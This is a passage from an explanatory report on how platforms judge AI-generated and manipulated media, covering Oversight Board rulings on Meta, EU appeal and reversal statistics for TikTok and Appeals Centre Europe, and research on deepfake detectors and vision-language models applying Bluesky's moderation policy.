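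An audit score measures how often a moderator agrees with the auditor, which can differ from how often moderators agree with each other. Two moderators who each match the auditor on 90% of yes-or-no decisions will agree with each other on 82% of posts if their mistakes are unrelated. They could agree on as few as 80% if they never make the same mistake, or on 100% if they make all the same ones. Both measures would also have to be broken down by rule, because high scores on spam and nudity could keep a platform's overall figure high even if reviewers were split on satire.

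Even a good score for ordinary reviewers would reveal little about how Meta decides whether media is deceptive. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the "High Risk" label, and only after someone escalates a post to them, according to *AI-Generated Video During the Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board's full ruling on a fake video of damage in Haifa, Israel.

Many posts never reach a human reviewer. Six users reported the Haifa video nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a person. In another case, a Scottish councillor and one other user reported a fake video of her, then appealed when it stayed up, but no person reviewed it either time. A double-review score would not cover posts like these.

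### The Oversight Board's cases

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020, makes binding decisions on individual posts. Its rulings are useful here because two sets of trained people examine the same post under the same written rules and explain their answers.

The Oversight Board's cases can't show how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picks cases that could affect many users or raise important policy questions, according to *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*. Users can also remove cases from the record. In May 2026, the Board dropped a case it had accepted about an eight-second AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar because the user had deleted the post, according to *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*.

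Meta has disputed the Oversight Board's account of how it enforces its rules. After a 2025 ruling on scams that use celebrity deepfakes, a Meta spokesperson called many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*.

| Case | Meta's decision | Board's decision | What divided them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped video of President Biden, 2024 | Leave up | Leave up | Whether the rule made sense |
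| Audio of two Kurdish politicians, 2025 | No label | Label | Whether to label every copy |
| Protest video with pro-Duterte sound, 2025 | Leave up | Leave up with a "High Risk" label | Risk of deceiving the public |
| AI video of damage in Haifa, March 2026 | No label | "High Risk AI" label | Risk of deceiving, and who must act on it |
| AI video of a Scottish councillor, September 2026 | Leave up, no label | Remove as hate speech | Which rule applied, and whether a joke was likely to deceive |
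| AI video of a female campaigner, September 2026 | Leave up | Remove as harassment | What the harassment rule covered |

Meta and the Board rarely disagreed about whether a clip was authentic and much more often differed over its likely effect or which rule covered it.

### Disagreements about the rule

In the Biden case, Meta and the Board interpreted the post and the rule the same way. The policy prohibited AI-altered media that would mislead an average user into believing a person had said words they never said, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). The looped clip fell outside the policy because the editor had not used AI and the false impression concerned what Biden did, not what he said. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". Meta said its harassment policy allows such accusations against adult public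 figures because they can be part of political debate.

The Board upheld Meta's decision but called the policy "incoherent". According to Atlanta Black Star, the Board objected that the policy depended on how content was made instead of the harm it was supposed to prevent. The rule could be reliable without being valid, because two moderators could have applied it with almost perfect agreement and both cleared a clip that gave a false and damaging impression.

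The campaigner case was about how far a rule extended. Someone used AI to alter a news interview in which a young Muslim woman spoke about women's health education. In the altered video, she says she has been appointed to an official health role and will demonstrate how to stay in shape, then exercises absurdly and gives diet advice while eating junk food.

Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) gives the company's reasons for leaving the video up. Meta's harassment policy lets private adults have "unwanted manipulated imagery" of themselves removed, but Meta did not think this covered false depictions of someone's conduct. The Board ruled that the video was bullying and harassment. Kitson's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (2026) reports that the Board also asked Meta to widen its definition of manipulated imagery to cover deepfakes that give private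 people false words or actions. The existing wording may therefore have given some support to Meta's narrower reading.

Neither side's decision depended on whether viewers believed the video. A viewer could recognise it as a crude joke and still join in mocking the woman. Similar images and videos of her had drawn tens of millions of views. A reviewer who had only the labels "deceptive" and "creative" might well have chosen "creative" and left the harassing video up.

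### Disagreements about who would be deceived

Someone added chants of "Duterte" and a Filipino protest song to a video of a protest in Serbia, so that it appeared to show support in the Netherlands for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. A user shared it within days of Duterte's extradition to the International Criminal Court in March 2025, and about 100,000 people viewed it. Meta's Oversight Board agreed with the company that the video could stay up but wanted a "High Risk" label on it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

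On June 15, 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a wholly fabricated video of ruined buildings, with text saying it was live from Haifa. The post received more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated. But the user who took the case to the Board complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake.

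Meta and the Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up because it was unlikely to lead directly to violence, but they disagreed about the label. Meta's policy teams looked at the video only after the Board had chosen the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent. The Board considered the risk as it stood when the video appeared, with missiles falling on the real city, and found that Meta should have escalated it then. Part of this disagreement is about timing. The same clip can be dangerous during a war and harmless months later, so two judges who review it on different dates may both be reasonable.

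The case also shows that evidence of intent can come from outside the video. The Board noticed signs that the page was deceptive and asked Meta who ran it. Meta investigated and disabled the accounts of three administrators, one for misrepresenting their identity, one for belonging to the owner of an already disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. The page had been eligible to earn money through a Meta program. These facts are better evidence of the poster's motives than anything in the video, and an annotator who saw only the clip would not have known them.

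The case in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) comes closest to a direct dispute over deception and satire. A realistic video from November 2025 shows a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". She never said this, and her face was slightly out of sync with the sound. The video was posted in an album with an apparently genuine photograph of her at a protest against the far right. The album and video received more than 5,000 views.

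Meta gave the video no label. On its page about the case (2026), which has the same title, Meta explains that the video seemed intended for comedic effect and was therefore unlikely to create a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. Meta's rule for this label doesn't mention intent, so Meta was using the maker's apparent intent as evidence of the video's effect. That inference is reasonable when viewers can see the joke, but it is less convincing for a realistic clip in an album with a real photograph of the same woman, where some viewers may take the words as proof of what they already suspected about her.

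Meta also argued that no election or crisis was imminent and that few people had engaged with the post. A majority of the Board found these arguments "unconvincing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). Some members saw the video as a familiar kind of political satire that needed only an ordinary AI label.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech, but it also considered what should have happened if the video had not broken that rule. Judges who had the same video and the same policies gave four answers to the question:

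| Who | What the misinformation rules required |
|---|---|
| Meta | No label |
| One minority of the Board | The ordinary "AI Info" label |
| The majority | The "High Risk AI" label |
| Another minority | Removal |

Nobody in this dispute argued that the video was real, but the Board's members still disagreed after further discussion of the evidence. They differed over how much weight to give the harm, the political nature of the speech and Meta's habit of applying few labels. The minority that favored removal cited that habit as one reason, so some of the disagreement was about Meta's enforcement more than the clip.

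They also split over the hate speech ruling. Meta thought the invented quotation was about the actions of some refugees. The majority thought it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, while a minority thought it targeted the politician and her supposed views. In satire, a character's words often differ from the view the maker is attacking, so judges first have to decide whose opinion they are reading. Attributing an offensive sentence to an opponent can attack the opponent, the people the sentence describes, or both.

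### Identical copies, different treatment

In the cases above, different judges reached different answers about the same post. A platform can also be inconsistent by labeling one copy of a clip and not another, even if every judge would have given both the same label. Disagreement between judges calls for clearer rules or better evidence, while labeling copies consistently mostly requires finding them and applying the same decision to each.

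The Oversight Board addressed the second problem in a 2025 case from Iraqi Kurdistan. Less than two weeks before parliamentary elections in October 2024, a media outlet affiliated with one of the main parties posted two minutes of audio on Facebook. The caption said it was a recording of two brothers from the rival party, Bafel and Qubad Talabani, discussing "sinister plans" to rig the vote. In *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, the Board found that the audio was probably manipulated and overturned Meta's decision not to label it. The Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale* calls Meta's failure to automatically label all instances of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable".

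The same problem appeared in the later cases. Fact-checkers had already rated videos similar to the pro-Duterte one as false, but nobody reviewed the copy that reached the Board, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025). In the Haifa case, the news agency AFP had rated a nearly identical TikTok video false. Outside the United States, Meta extends such ratings to identical and near-identical posts, and a false rating reduces a post's reach. The Oversight Board thought the added text, which presented the footage as live from Haifa, might have stopped Meta's systems from matching this copy. Weeks later, the Board found several versions of the video and related screenshots on Meta's platforms, none with a label.

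Meta says it can automatically identify and label only still images, using the signals that many AI tools embed in their files. For audio and video, it relies on users to disclose that they used AI or on its policy teams to review the post. The Oversight Board accepted that some tools don't embed these signals and that users can easily strip them out. It still held Meta responsible for improving its systems, and cited reports that Meta did not consistently mark the output of its own AI tools.

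These limits explain why Meta might miss the first copy of a fake, but they explain less well why it would miss the second. It is hard to detect that an unfamiliar video is synthetic, but once someone has judged a clip, a system only has to recognise the same clip again. Meta already does this when it extends fact-checkers' ratings to other copies. Near-copies are harder because a caption, a crop or new music may change the file, and Meta has to choose how similar two posts must be before a decision applies to both.

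Even when reviewers agree perfectly, a platform can treat copies of the same fake differently. Suppose a platform has 200 copies of a fake that every reviewer would call deceptive. If user reports bring only 20 copies to a reviewer, the other 180 remain unlabelled. If the platform instead applies the first decision to all 200 copies, it treats them consistently but also repeats any mistake. A wrong decision about a popular parody would then remove or label every copy of it. Platforms that match copies therefore need more reliable first decisions than platforms that review each post separately.

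Some files also deserve different treatment in different places. A label stating that a clip is AI-generated is true of every copy, but a judgment that the clip is likely to deceive may not be, because one user may post it as news and another as an example of a fake. Meta recognises this in its response to the campaigner ruling, where it promises to act on other posts that are "identical and in the same context" when this is "technically and operationally possible". Requiring the same context protects someone who reposts a video to criticise it, but it also gives Meta a good deal of discretion, because someone has to decide whether two contexts are the same. Elon Musk's repost of the Kohls parody, for example, was the same clip in a different context, so a judgment about the repost would have been a poor guide to the original.

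## Appeals and what reversal rates show

When someone appeals a moderation decision, a second judge reviews the same post. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that this review changes, and platforms in the EU publish figures on it that cover millions of cases. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 88% of the EU removals of edited and AI-generated media that users appealed. That suggests many of the first decisions were poor, but it doesn't mean that 88% of all removals were wrong, and it doesn't show how often moderators mistake satire for deception.

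### From the platform to an outside body

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the EU the right to challenge a platform's decision about their content or account, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute settlement body. Suppose TikTok removes the comedian's AI video of a finance minister taxing garden gnomes. According to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), which the company filed under the EU's disinformation code, the comedian would get an in-app notice within minutes, naming the rule the video supposedly broke. If they pressed "disagree" within 180 days, a human moderator would review the video.

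If the moderator upheld the removal, the comedian could go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), users pay nothing. Staff check that the dispute is within scope, ask the platform for the content, and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. They don't judge the policies themselves. A decision took 65 days on average, by which time a topical joke would be out of date. The decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith.

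People can also complain that a platform left up a post they reported. A reversal rate that combines these complaints with those from people whose posts came down is hard to interpret, because the first group thinks the platform was too lenient and the second thinks it was too strict.

In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These include removals, account suspensions and reduced visibility of posts. The totals cover every kind of rule, so they don't show how often platforms reversed decisions about deceptive media.

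Far fewer disputes reach outside bodies. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports more than 1,800 cases, and platforms lost 52% of those resolved. Appeals Centre Europe alone reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes in the year to March 2026, so the 1,800 figure probably covers a shorter period.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. This rate varied widely between types of dispute.

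| Dispute | Decisions after review | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Misinformation left up | 310 | 31% |
| Other posts left up | 413 | 60% |
| Posts removed, all policies | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts removed as misinformation | 12 | 0% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The zero reversal rate for removed misinformation comes from a chart that shows one undivided bar for the 12 cases. The chart runs from the highest reversal rate to the lowest, and misinformation is at the bottom, so the Centre must have sided with the platform every time. Counting posts left up as well, the Centre agreed with the platform in 226 of 322 misinformation disputes.

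Almost half of the cases the Centre reviewed concerned hate speech that platforms had left up. Without those cases, the overall reversal rate would be 48% instead of 59%. The mix of cases also affects comparisons between platforms. The Centre ruled against TikTok more often than Instagram over hate speech left up (83% compared with 74%), but less often over all posts left up (63% compared with 71%). Hate speech accounted for about half of the TikTok disputes and nearly three quarters of the Instagram ones.

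The Centre may agree with platforms on misinformation because moderators judge it well, or because the rules allow some false content. TikTok removes false content only if it can also cause harm, and leaves up what it calls "simply inaccurate information". A user who reports a false but harmless video can therefore be right about the facts and still lose the dispute, so part of the 31% may reflect users misunderstanding the rule.

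Reversal rates also depend on who complains. Three civil society organisations that work on hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed, and won 68% of them. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84%. These organisations know the platforms' rules and can pick strong cases. In March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts around one football match, and the Centre upheld all 20 that it had reviewed. Reversal rates from such cases show that platforms miss some clear violations, but not what share of ordinary decisions they get wrong.

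### An AI-altered newsreader

The Centre does not publish a separate reversal rate for synthetic media, but it describes one case in detail. In March 2026, International Media Support, a non-profit that supports journalism, complained about a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Someone had added an artificial voice-over and used AI to match the presenter's lips to it. TikTok had left the video up.

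Appeals Centre Europe ruled that the video used a trusted news source to mislead people about a matter of public importance, which broke TikTok's rule on AI-generated content. The organisation had complained under the misinformation policy, so the two sides started from different rules, as Meta and its Oversight Board did in some of their cases. The video was still online in mid-April. Of the more than 1,000 decisions the Centre made for the three hate speech organisations, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Platforms rejected the others or did not reply, so an outside ruling often does not resolve the disagreement.

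The newsreader case was easier to judge than most disputes about satire because a reviewer could see the manipulation, the video imitated a real news source, and nobody seems to have argued that it was a joke. If the same voice-over had announced an absurd tax, the reviewer would have had to decide whether viewers would believe it.

A dispute about an artistic photograph also depended on a visible detail, so a reviewer could settle it without deciding whether the picture was art. Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's nude picture in which both nipples were blurred. The Centre found that the blurring met Meta's rules and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, which Meta did.

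### Decisions made without seeing the content

The Centre made another 7,378 decisions, 72% of its total, by default. If a platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without reviewing it. These decisions penalise the platform for not cooperating and contain no second opinion about the post.

The 59% reversal rate leaves out cases in which platforms didn't give the Centre the content. Leaving them out is better than counting them all as reversals, which would raise the rate to 88%. But the remaining cases may not be typical, because platforms determine which content the Centre sees. The true rate could be anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every unseen case, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them. It could be close to 59% only if the cases that platforms supplied resemble those they didn't.

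There are reasons to doubt this. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of a user's profile. Default decisions accounted for about two thirds of the rulings on removed posts, but only about a third of those on posts left up, where the Centre can use the link the user provided. A satirist whose video was removed is therefore less likely to get a real review than someone complaining that a satirical video is still online.

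### TikTok's reversals for AI media

The most relevant figures come from TikTok, which reports removals, appeals and reversals separately for its policy on edited media and AI-generated content. The table gives EU totals from TikTok's reports on January to June and July to December 2025.

| Policy | Period in 2025 | Removed | Appealed | Reversed | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of removals |
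|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and AI media | Jan–June | 24,213 | 2,344 | 1,839 | 78.5% | 7.6% |
| | July–Dec | 170,680 | 37,409 | 32,783 | 87.6% | 19.2% |
| Misinformation | Jan–June | 207,646 | 47,496 | 31,688 | 66.7% | 15.3% |
| | July–Dec | 218,163 | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% | 20.8% |
| Civic and election integrity | Jan–June | 50,307 | 8,704 | 7,235 | 83.1% | 14.4% |
| | July–Dec | 26,615 | 5,888 | 4,637 | 78.8% | 17.4% |

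The last column is approximate. Users have 180 days to appeal, so some appeals concern videos that TikTok removed in an earlier period. The removal totals may also leave out videos that TikTok later restored. If they do, the 19.2% for AI media falls to about 16%.

Between the two halves of the year, removals of AI media rose sevenfold and appeals rose sixteenfold. The number of videos with an AI label, which either TikTok or the creator can add, rose much less, from 14.1 million to 32.5 million. TikTok therefore seems to have received more AI content and also enforced the policy more aggressively or detected more videos.

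The reversal rate alone shows little of this change. In the second half of 2024, TikTok removed 50,806 videos under the policy. Users appealed only 704 of the removals, and TikTok reversed 510 of those, or 72%. A year later the reversal rate had risen to 88%, but reversals had gone from 1% of removals to 19%, because users appealed a much larger share of removals.

Software probably made many of the first decisions. TikTok found 96% of the AI videos it removed in late 2025 without a user report, and removed 92% before anyone had viewed them, up from 46% a year earlier. Its software scans uploads, removes clear violations and sends less certain cases to moderators. TikTok doesn't separate these two groups in its appeal figures, so outsiders can't tell how many reversals were people overruling software rather than other people.

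In late 2025, the reversal rate for AI media was between 82% and 95% in every EU country. This narrow range is consistent with a single detection system that makes similar mistakes everywhere. The rates for misinformation varied more. In early 2025, TikTok reversed 91% of appealed misinformation removals in France but only 30% in Romania. Half a year later, the rates were 84% and 57%. Differences in moderators, elections or the kinds of people who appeal could each explain the gap, but the rates don't show which.

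When TikTok removes a video before anyone has watched it, the company has no comments or reports to show whether the video deceives people. The first judge has to predict its effect from the file, the caption and the account.

Besides deception, the policy bans realistic depictions of people under 18 and, when TikTok learns of it, the use of a private adult's likeness without permission. In its second report for 2025, TikTok still listed its older bans on fake news sources and fake crisis events, although it had changed that wording during the year, so the removals may not all fall under the same version of the rule. TikTok gives no figures for videos that their makers called satire, so the 88% can't be split into mistakes about jokes and other mistakes.

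### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People appeal when they think they have a case, so appealed decisions contain more mistakes than decisions in general. Suppose 3% of a platform's removals are wrong, and users appeal half of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones. About 61% of the appealed removals would then be wrong.

- Of the 30,000 people whose posts should have stayed up, 15,000 appeal.
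- Of the 970,000 people whose posts broke the rules, 9,700 appeal.
- A perfect reviewer gets 24,700 appeals and reverses 15,000 of them, or 61%.

The platform was right 97% of the time, but its reversal rate is 61%. In general, if e is the error rate, a is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b is the share of the others who do, a perfect reviewer's reversal rate is

R = ea/(ea + (1 − e)b)

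R equals e only if a equals b, that is, if people whose posts broke the rules appeal as often as people whose posts didn't. In the example, a is fifty times b. The result is also very sensitive to b, which depends on how easy it is to appeal and what users stand to lose.

| Share of correctly treated users who appeal | Total appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,700 | 61% |
| 5% | 63,500 | 24% |
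| 10% | 112,000 | 13% |

The platform makes the same 30,000 mistakes in each row. If it made the "disagree" button more prominent and more people with weak cases pressed it, its reversal rate would fall without any improvement in moderation. A platform that made appeals so difficult that only the most determined and most obviously wronged users got through could have a higher reversal rate than a platform that made more mistakes.

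In late 2025, TikTok removed 2,044 advertisements in the EU under its misinformation rules for advertisers and recorded no appeals in any member state, so there is no reversal rate to calculate. The lack of appeals does not show that every removal was correct, because advertisers may have found it easier to upload a different ad.

Dividing reversals by all removals gives a more useful figure than the reversal rate, which usually overstates the error rate. In the example, 15,000 reversals out of 1,000,000 removals is 1.5%, half the true error rate, because half the users whose content was wrongly removed never appealed. This share is usually too low, and if every reversal is correct, the true error rate is at least this high.

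By this measure, TikTok's figures for AI media are much worse than the example's, with reversals at 16% to 19% of removals. If the error rate were 3%, correct reversals couldn't exceed 3% of removals, even if every wrongly treated user appealed. So selection explains why the reversal rate is as high as 88%, but not why TikTok restored so many videos. Either at least 16% of removals were wrong, or many reversals didn't correct a mistake. If only half the wrongly treated users appealed, as in the example, and every reversal was correct, the error rate would be about 32% to 38%.

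Rare violations also lead to high reversal rates, even without selection. In the earlier example of two judges and two batches of 100 posts, judge B would reverse half of judge A's flags in the batch where deceptive posts were rare, but only a tenth in the evenly split batch. Appeals of removals cover only posts the first judge flagged. Kappa also depends on the posts the first judge cleared, and almost nobody asks for a second opinion on those.

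### What changes between the first decision and the appeal

A reviewer may reverse a decision because they know more than the first judge did. The comedian can point out that the account posts nothing but jokes, or that the caption labelled the clip as satire. TikTok's policy on AI media also depends on facts that the uploader knows and a moderator often doesn't, such as whether a realistic-looking person is an adult or gave permission. Both judges may have decided sensibly with the information they had. The reversal then shows that the first judge needed more evidence rather than a clearer rule.

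Extra information can also mislead. Someone who made a fake news report to earn advertising money can describe it as satire in an appeal, as the account behind the Merz video did on its profile. A reviewer who believes this will reverse a correct decision, and the platform will count the reversal as a corrected mistake in its figures.

The reviewer usually knows what the first judge decided, since only a removed post can lead to an appeal against removal. They may defer to a colleague, or assume that a user who bothers to appeal has a point. In the example with 1,000,000 removals, suppose the reviewer recognises every mistake but, out of deference, lets a fifth of them stand. The reversal rate drops from 61% to 49%, and 3,000 more people lose an appeal they should have won. A bias towards the user would raise the rate, and the published totals would show neither effect.

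Reviewers make ordinary mistakes as well. If the reviewer in the example is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first decision was correct, they will restore 13,500 posts that should have stayed up and 970 that should not have. The reversal rate is then 59%, close to the perfect reviewer's 61%. That difference is too small to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

An upheld decision isn't necessarily correct either. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* how TikTok penalised a post meant to expose false claims. The charity appealed with what it thought was a very strong case, but TikTok upheld the penalty without a meaningful explanation. TikTok's statistics would count this as a correct decision. A post that shows a fake in order to debunk it contains the same footage, so two judges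 who watch only the footage could easily agree and both be wrong.

### What a blind review of a random sample would add

To measure its error rate, a platform could have a second moderator review a random sample of its decisions without knowing the original decision or whether anyone had appealed. Random sampling removes the effect of who chooses to appeal.

The sample does not need to be huge. If 3% of removals are wrong, a reliable review of 1,000 random removals would find about 30 mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. This would estimate the error rate far better than the 61% from 24,700 appeals. For a policy with as many problems as TikTok's on AI media, reviewing 1,000 removals would estimate the error rate to within two or three percentage points.

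The sample should also include posts that the platform left up, or it will miss the fakes that nobody caught. Those posts are harder to sample because few of them are violations. If one in 200 AI-labelled videos broke the rules, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five violations. A platform could draw more heavily from videos that its software scored as borderline, then weight the results to represent all videos. It would also have to include some videos scored as harmless, or the sample would leave out the violations that the software scored most wrongly.

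Disagreement alone does not show which moderator was wrong. Someone with more time and evidence would have to review the disputed posts, along with some the moderators agreed on, in case both made the same mistake. On questions about effect and intent, even this reviewer may only be adding a third opinion. The platform should therefore publish the rate of disagreement between independent moderators separately from its estimate of errors.

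A platform could also use the review to find out why decisions change on appeal. It could show one group of moderators only what the first judge saw, a second group that material plus the user's explanation, and a third group all of this plus the first decision. If the second group restored many more videos than the first, missing context would be the main problem. If the third group changed fewer decisions than the second, reviewers would probably be deferring to their colleagues.

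TikTok says it audits appeals and investigates the causes of mistakes, so it already has some of the staff and procedures for a blind review. Its public appeal figures don't include an agreement rate. For the review to be informative about satire, TikTok would also have to record whether each maker had presented the video as a joke, and ask moderators separately whether the video looked real, whether viewers were likely to believe it, and whether the maker seemed to want them to. Moderators might agree on the first question and disagree on the other two, and a single figure for the whole policy would not show this.

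## Classifiers compared with people and with each other

Software makes many of the decisions that people appeal, and platforms and researchers usually judge it by how often it matches human labels. This works fairly well for a classifier that detects whether AI made a clip, because that question has a true answer. When a classifier judges whether a clip is deceptive, the human labels are also uncertain, so a low score may reflect poor labels, and a high score may mean only that the labels were easy to guess.

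### Why detecting AI is not detecting deception

Origin detectors look for traces of the generator, such as flicker between frames, unusual frequency patterns or unnatural blinking. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that a good score on this task is not evidence that a detector prevents deception. They focus on impersonation in live calls, such as a caller posing as a chief executive to request an urgent transfer. A detector may do worse outside the test, because newer generators leave fewer traces and compression destroys some of them. Even a perfect detector may not stop the fraud, because its warning may come too late or the victim may ignore it. When someone tried to impersonate a Ferrari executive, the recipient stopped the attack by checking for knowledge shared with the real executive, which required no analysis of the voice.

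Ho and colleagues limit their argument to live impersonation and accept that classifying single clips remains important for content moderation. Origin detection also falls short on platforms because much AI media deceives nobody. Only 75 of the 177 synthetic posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found were deepfakes, so a platform that treated every flag from a perfect detector as a deepfake would be right 42% of the time. The detector would miss a genuine photograph with a false caption, and it could not separate satire from fraud, because people can make both with the same generator.

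To measure prevention, Ho and colleagues would test a defence on whole conversations. Annotators would record whether independent evidence supports the caller's claimed identity, whether the request fits normal procedure, and whether the caller uses pressure such as urgency. The test would then measure how many attacks the defence stops before the victim complies and how many legitimate calls it lets through. The labels rely on observable cues, such as a refusal to allow a check, rather than guesses about intent. That should help annotators agree, but Ho and colleagues have not yet measured whether they do.

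### Sorting AI images into humor, art and misinformation

In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) built S-HArM, a dataset of 9,576 AI-generated images with their captions, to test classifiers on intent directly. Each of the three labels has 3,192 images. The researchers took the labels from where the post appeared or from what a Community Notes contributor had ticked, rather than having independent annotators look at each post.

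- **Reddit posts** got their label from the subreddit or its tags. An image in a subreddit for AI memes counted as humor, and one tagged as a showcase counted as art. The researchers kept popular posts and checked 20 random posts from each subreddit by hand.
- **Art on X** came from a community for AI art, if the post had at least five likes.
- **Misinformation on X** came from posts with a note that gave at least one reason for calling the post misleading and did not tick either satire field.
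- **Humor on X** came from posts with a note that ticked either satire field.

The last rule merges the two satire fields, which removes the distinction between jokes that might mislead people and jokes that clearly would not. The selection rules also don't mention whether other contributors had found the note helpful, so one person's opinion may have been enough. Because nobody labelled the posts twice, there is no figure for agreement between people to compare the classifiers with.

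Skoularikis and colleagues had too few real examples for training, especially of misinformation, so they collected posts with ordinary images, used Stable Diffusion to make synthetic versions of the images, and kept the original captions. This gave 87,522 examples, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The best classifier scored 96.6% on the validation data but only 71.6% on the real AI posts. Ho and colleagues warn about this kind of drop, in which a test score does not carry over to new material.

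| Label | Posts from X | Accuracy on X | Posts from Reddit | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor or satire | 436 | 13.6% | 2,756 | 69.6% |
| Art | 1,596 | 72.7% | 1,596 | 61.4% |
| Misinformation | 3,192 | 85.6% | 0 | – |

Even 71.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the labels closely match the platforms the posts came from. Labelling every Reddit post humor and every X post misinformation, without considering the image or caption, would score 62%. The classifier learned more than this rule, since it recognised most of the art on X although all its training examples of art came from Reddit. But it identified only about 59 of the 436 humorous posts on X, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels. Skoularikis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such posts in the training data.

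Humorous posts on X are also the most relevant group for enforcement, because they appear on the same platform as the misinformation and someone thought each one needed a note. The published "balanced accuracy" of 75.5% for X obscures the problem because it appears to give common labels more weight. A plain average of the three accuracies in the table is 57%.

A classifier that saw only the caption scored 65.4%, compared with 62.9% for one that saw only the image. Skoularikis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2, a general model that can read images and text, without training it on the task, and it scored 50.1%. Telling it to choose misinformation whenever it had to choose between misinformation and satire raised the score to 62.3%, and also asking it to describe the image first raised it to 66.7%. The instruction to choose misinformation helped on this dataset, but a platform that used it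 would treat borderline jokes as deception.

This version of Llama 3.2 is small and dates from 2024. The much stronger models of 2026 would probably score higher, but they could not recover a distinction that was lost in the labeling.

### Models applying Bluesky's written policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test on a different task, content moderation. It tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, using the social network Bluesky's written moderation policy of 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed part of the policy came from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

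Two researchers labelled 4,000 posts, agreeing with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled their disagreements. The posts came in four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, similar posts that it had not labelled, and posts from verified organisations. The table shows the results for the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, and F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low.

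| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more violations than Bluesky did, but roughly half or more of their flags were wrong. The recall figures are imprecise because only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, broke the rules. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, all four models reached an F1 of 0.92. This is weak evidence of skill, because 84% of those posts broke the rules and flagging every post would score 0.91.

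Majumdar and colleagues then compared the models with each other. On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma and Qwen had a Gwet's AC1 of 0.78, which implies that they gave the same answer on about 80% of posts. They agreed more often on the other three groups. Each model was more consistent with itself, keeping 95% to 96% of its answers when the researchers gave it more or less of the policy.

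To find out why the models differed, the researchers asked each one for a short justification and the policy passages that supported it. Gemma never cited 50% of the rules and Qwen never cited 48%. The rank correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.82 when they gave the same label and 0.58 when they gave different labels. For posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. Meta and its Oversight Board also relied on different clauses of the same text in several cases. A model's stated reason doesn't prove how it reached its answer, and Gemma could have settled on the label before citing the definition.

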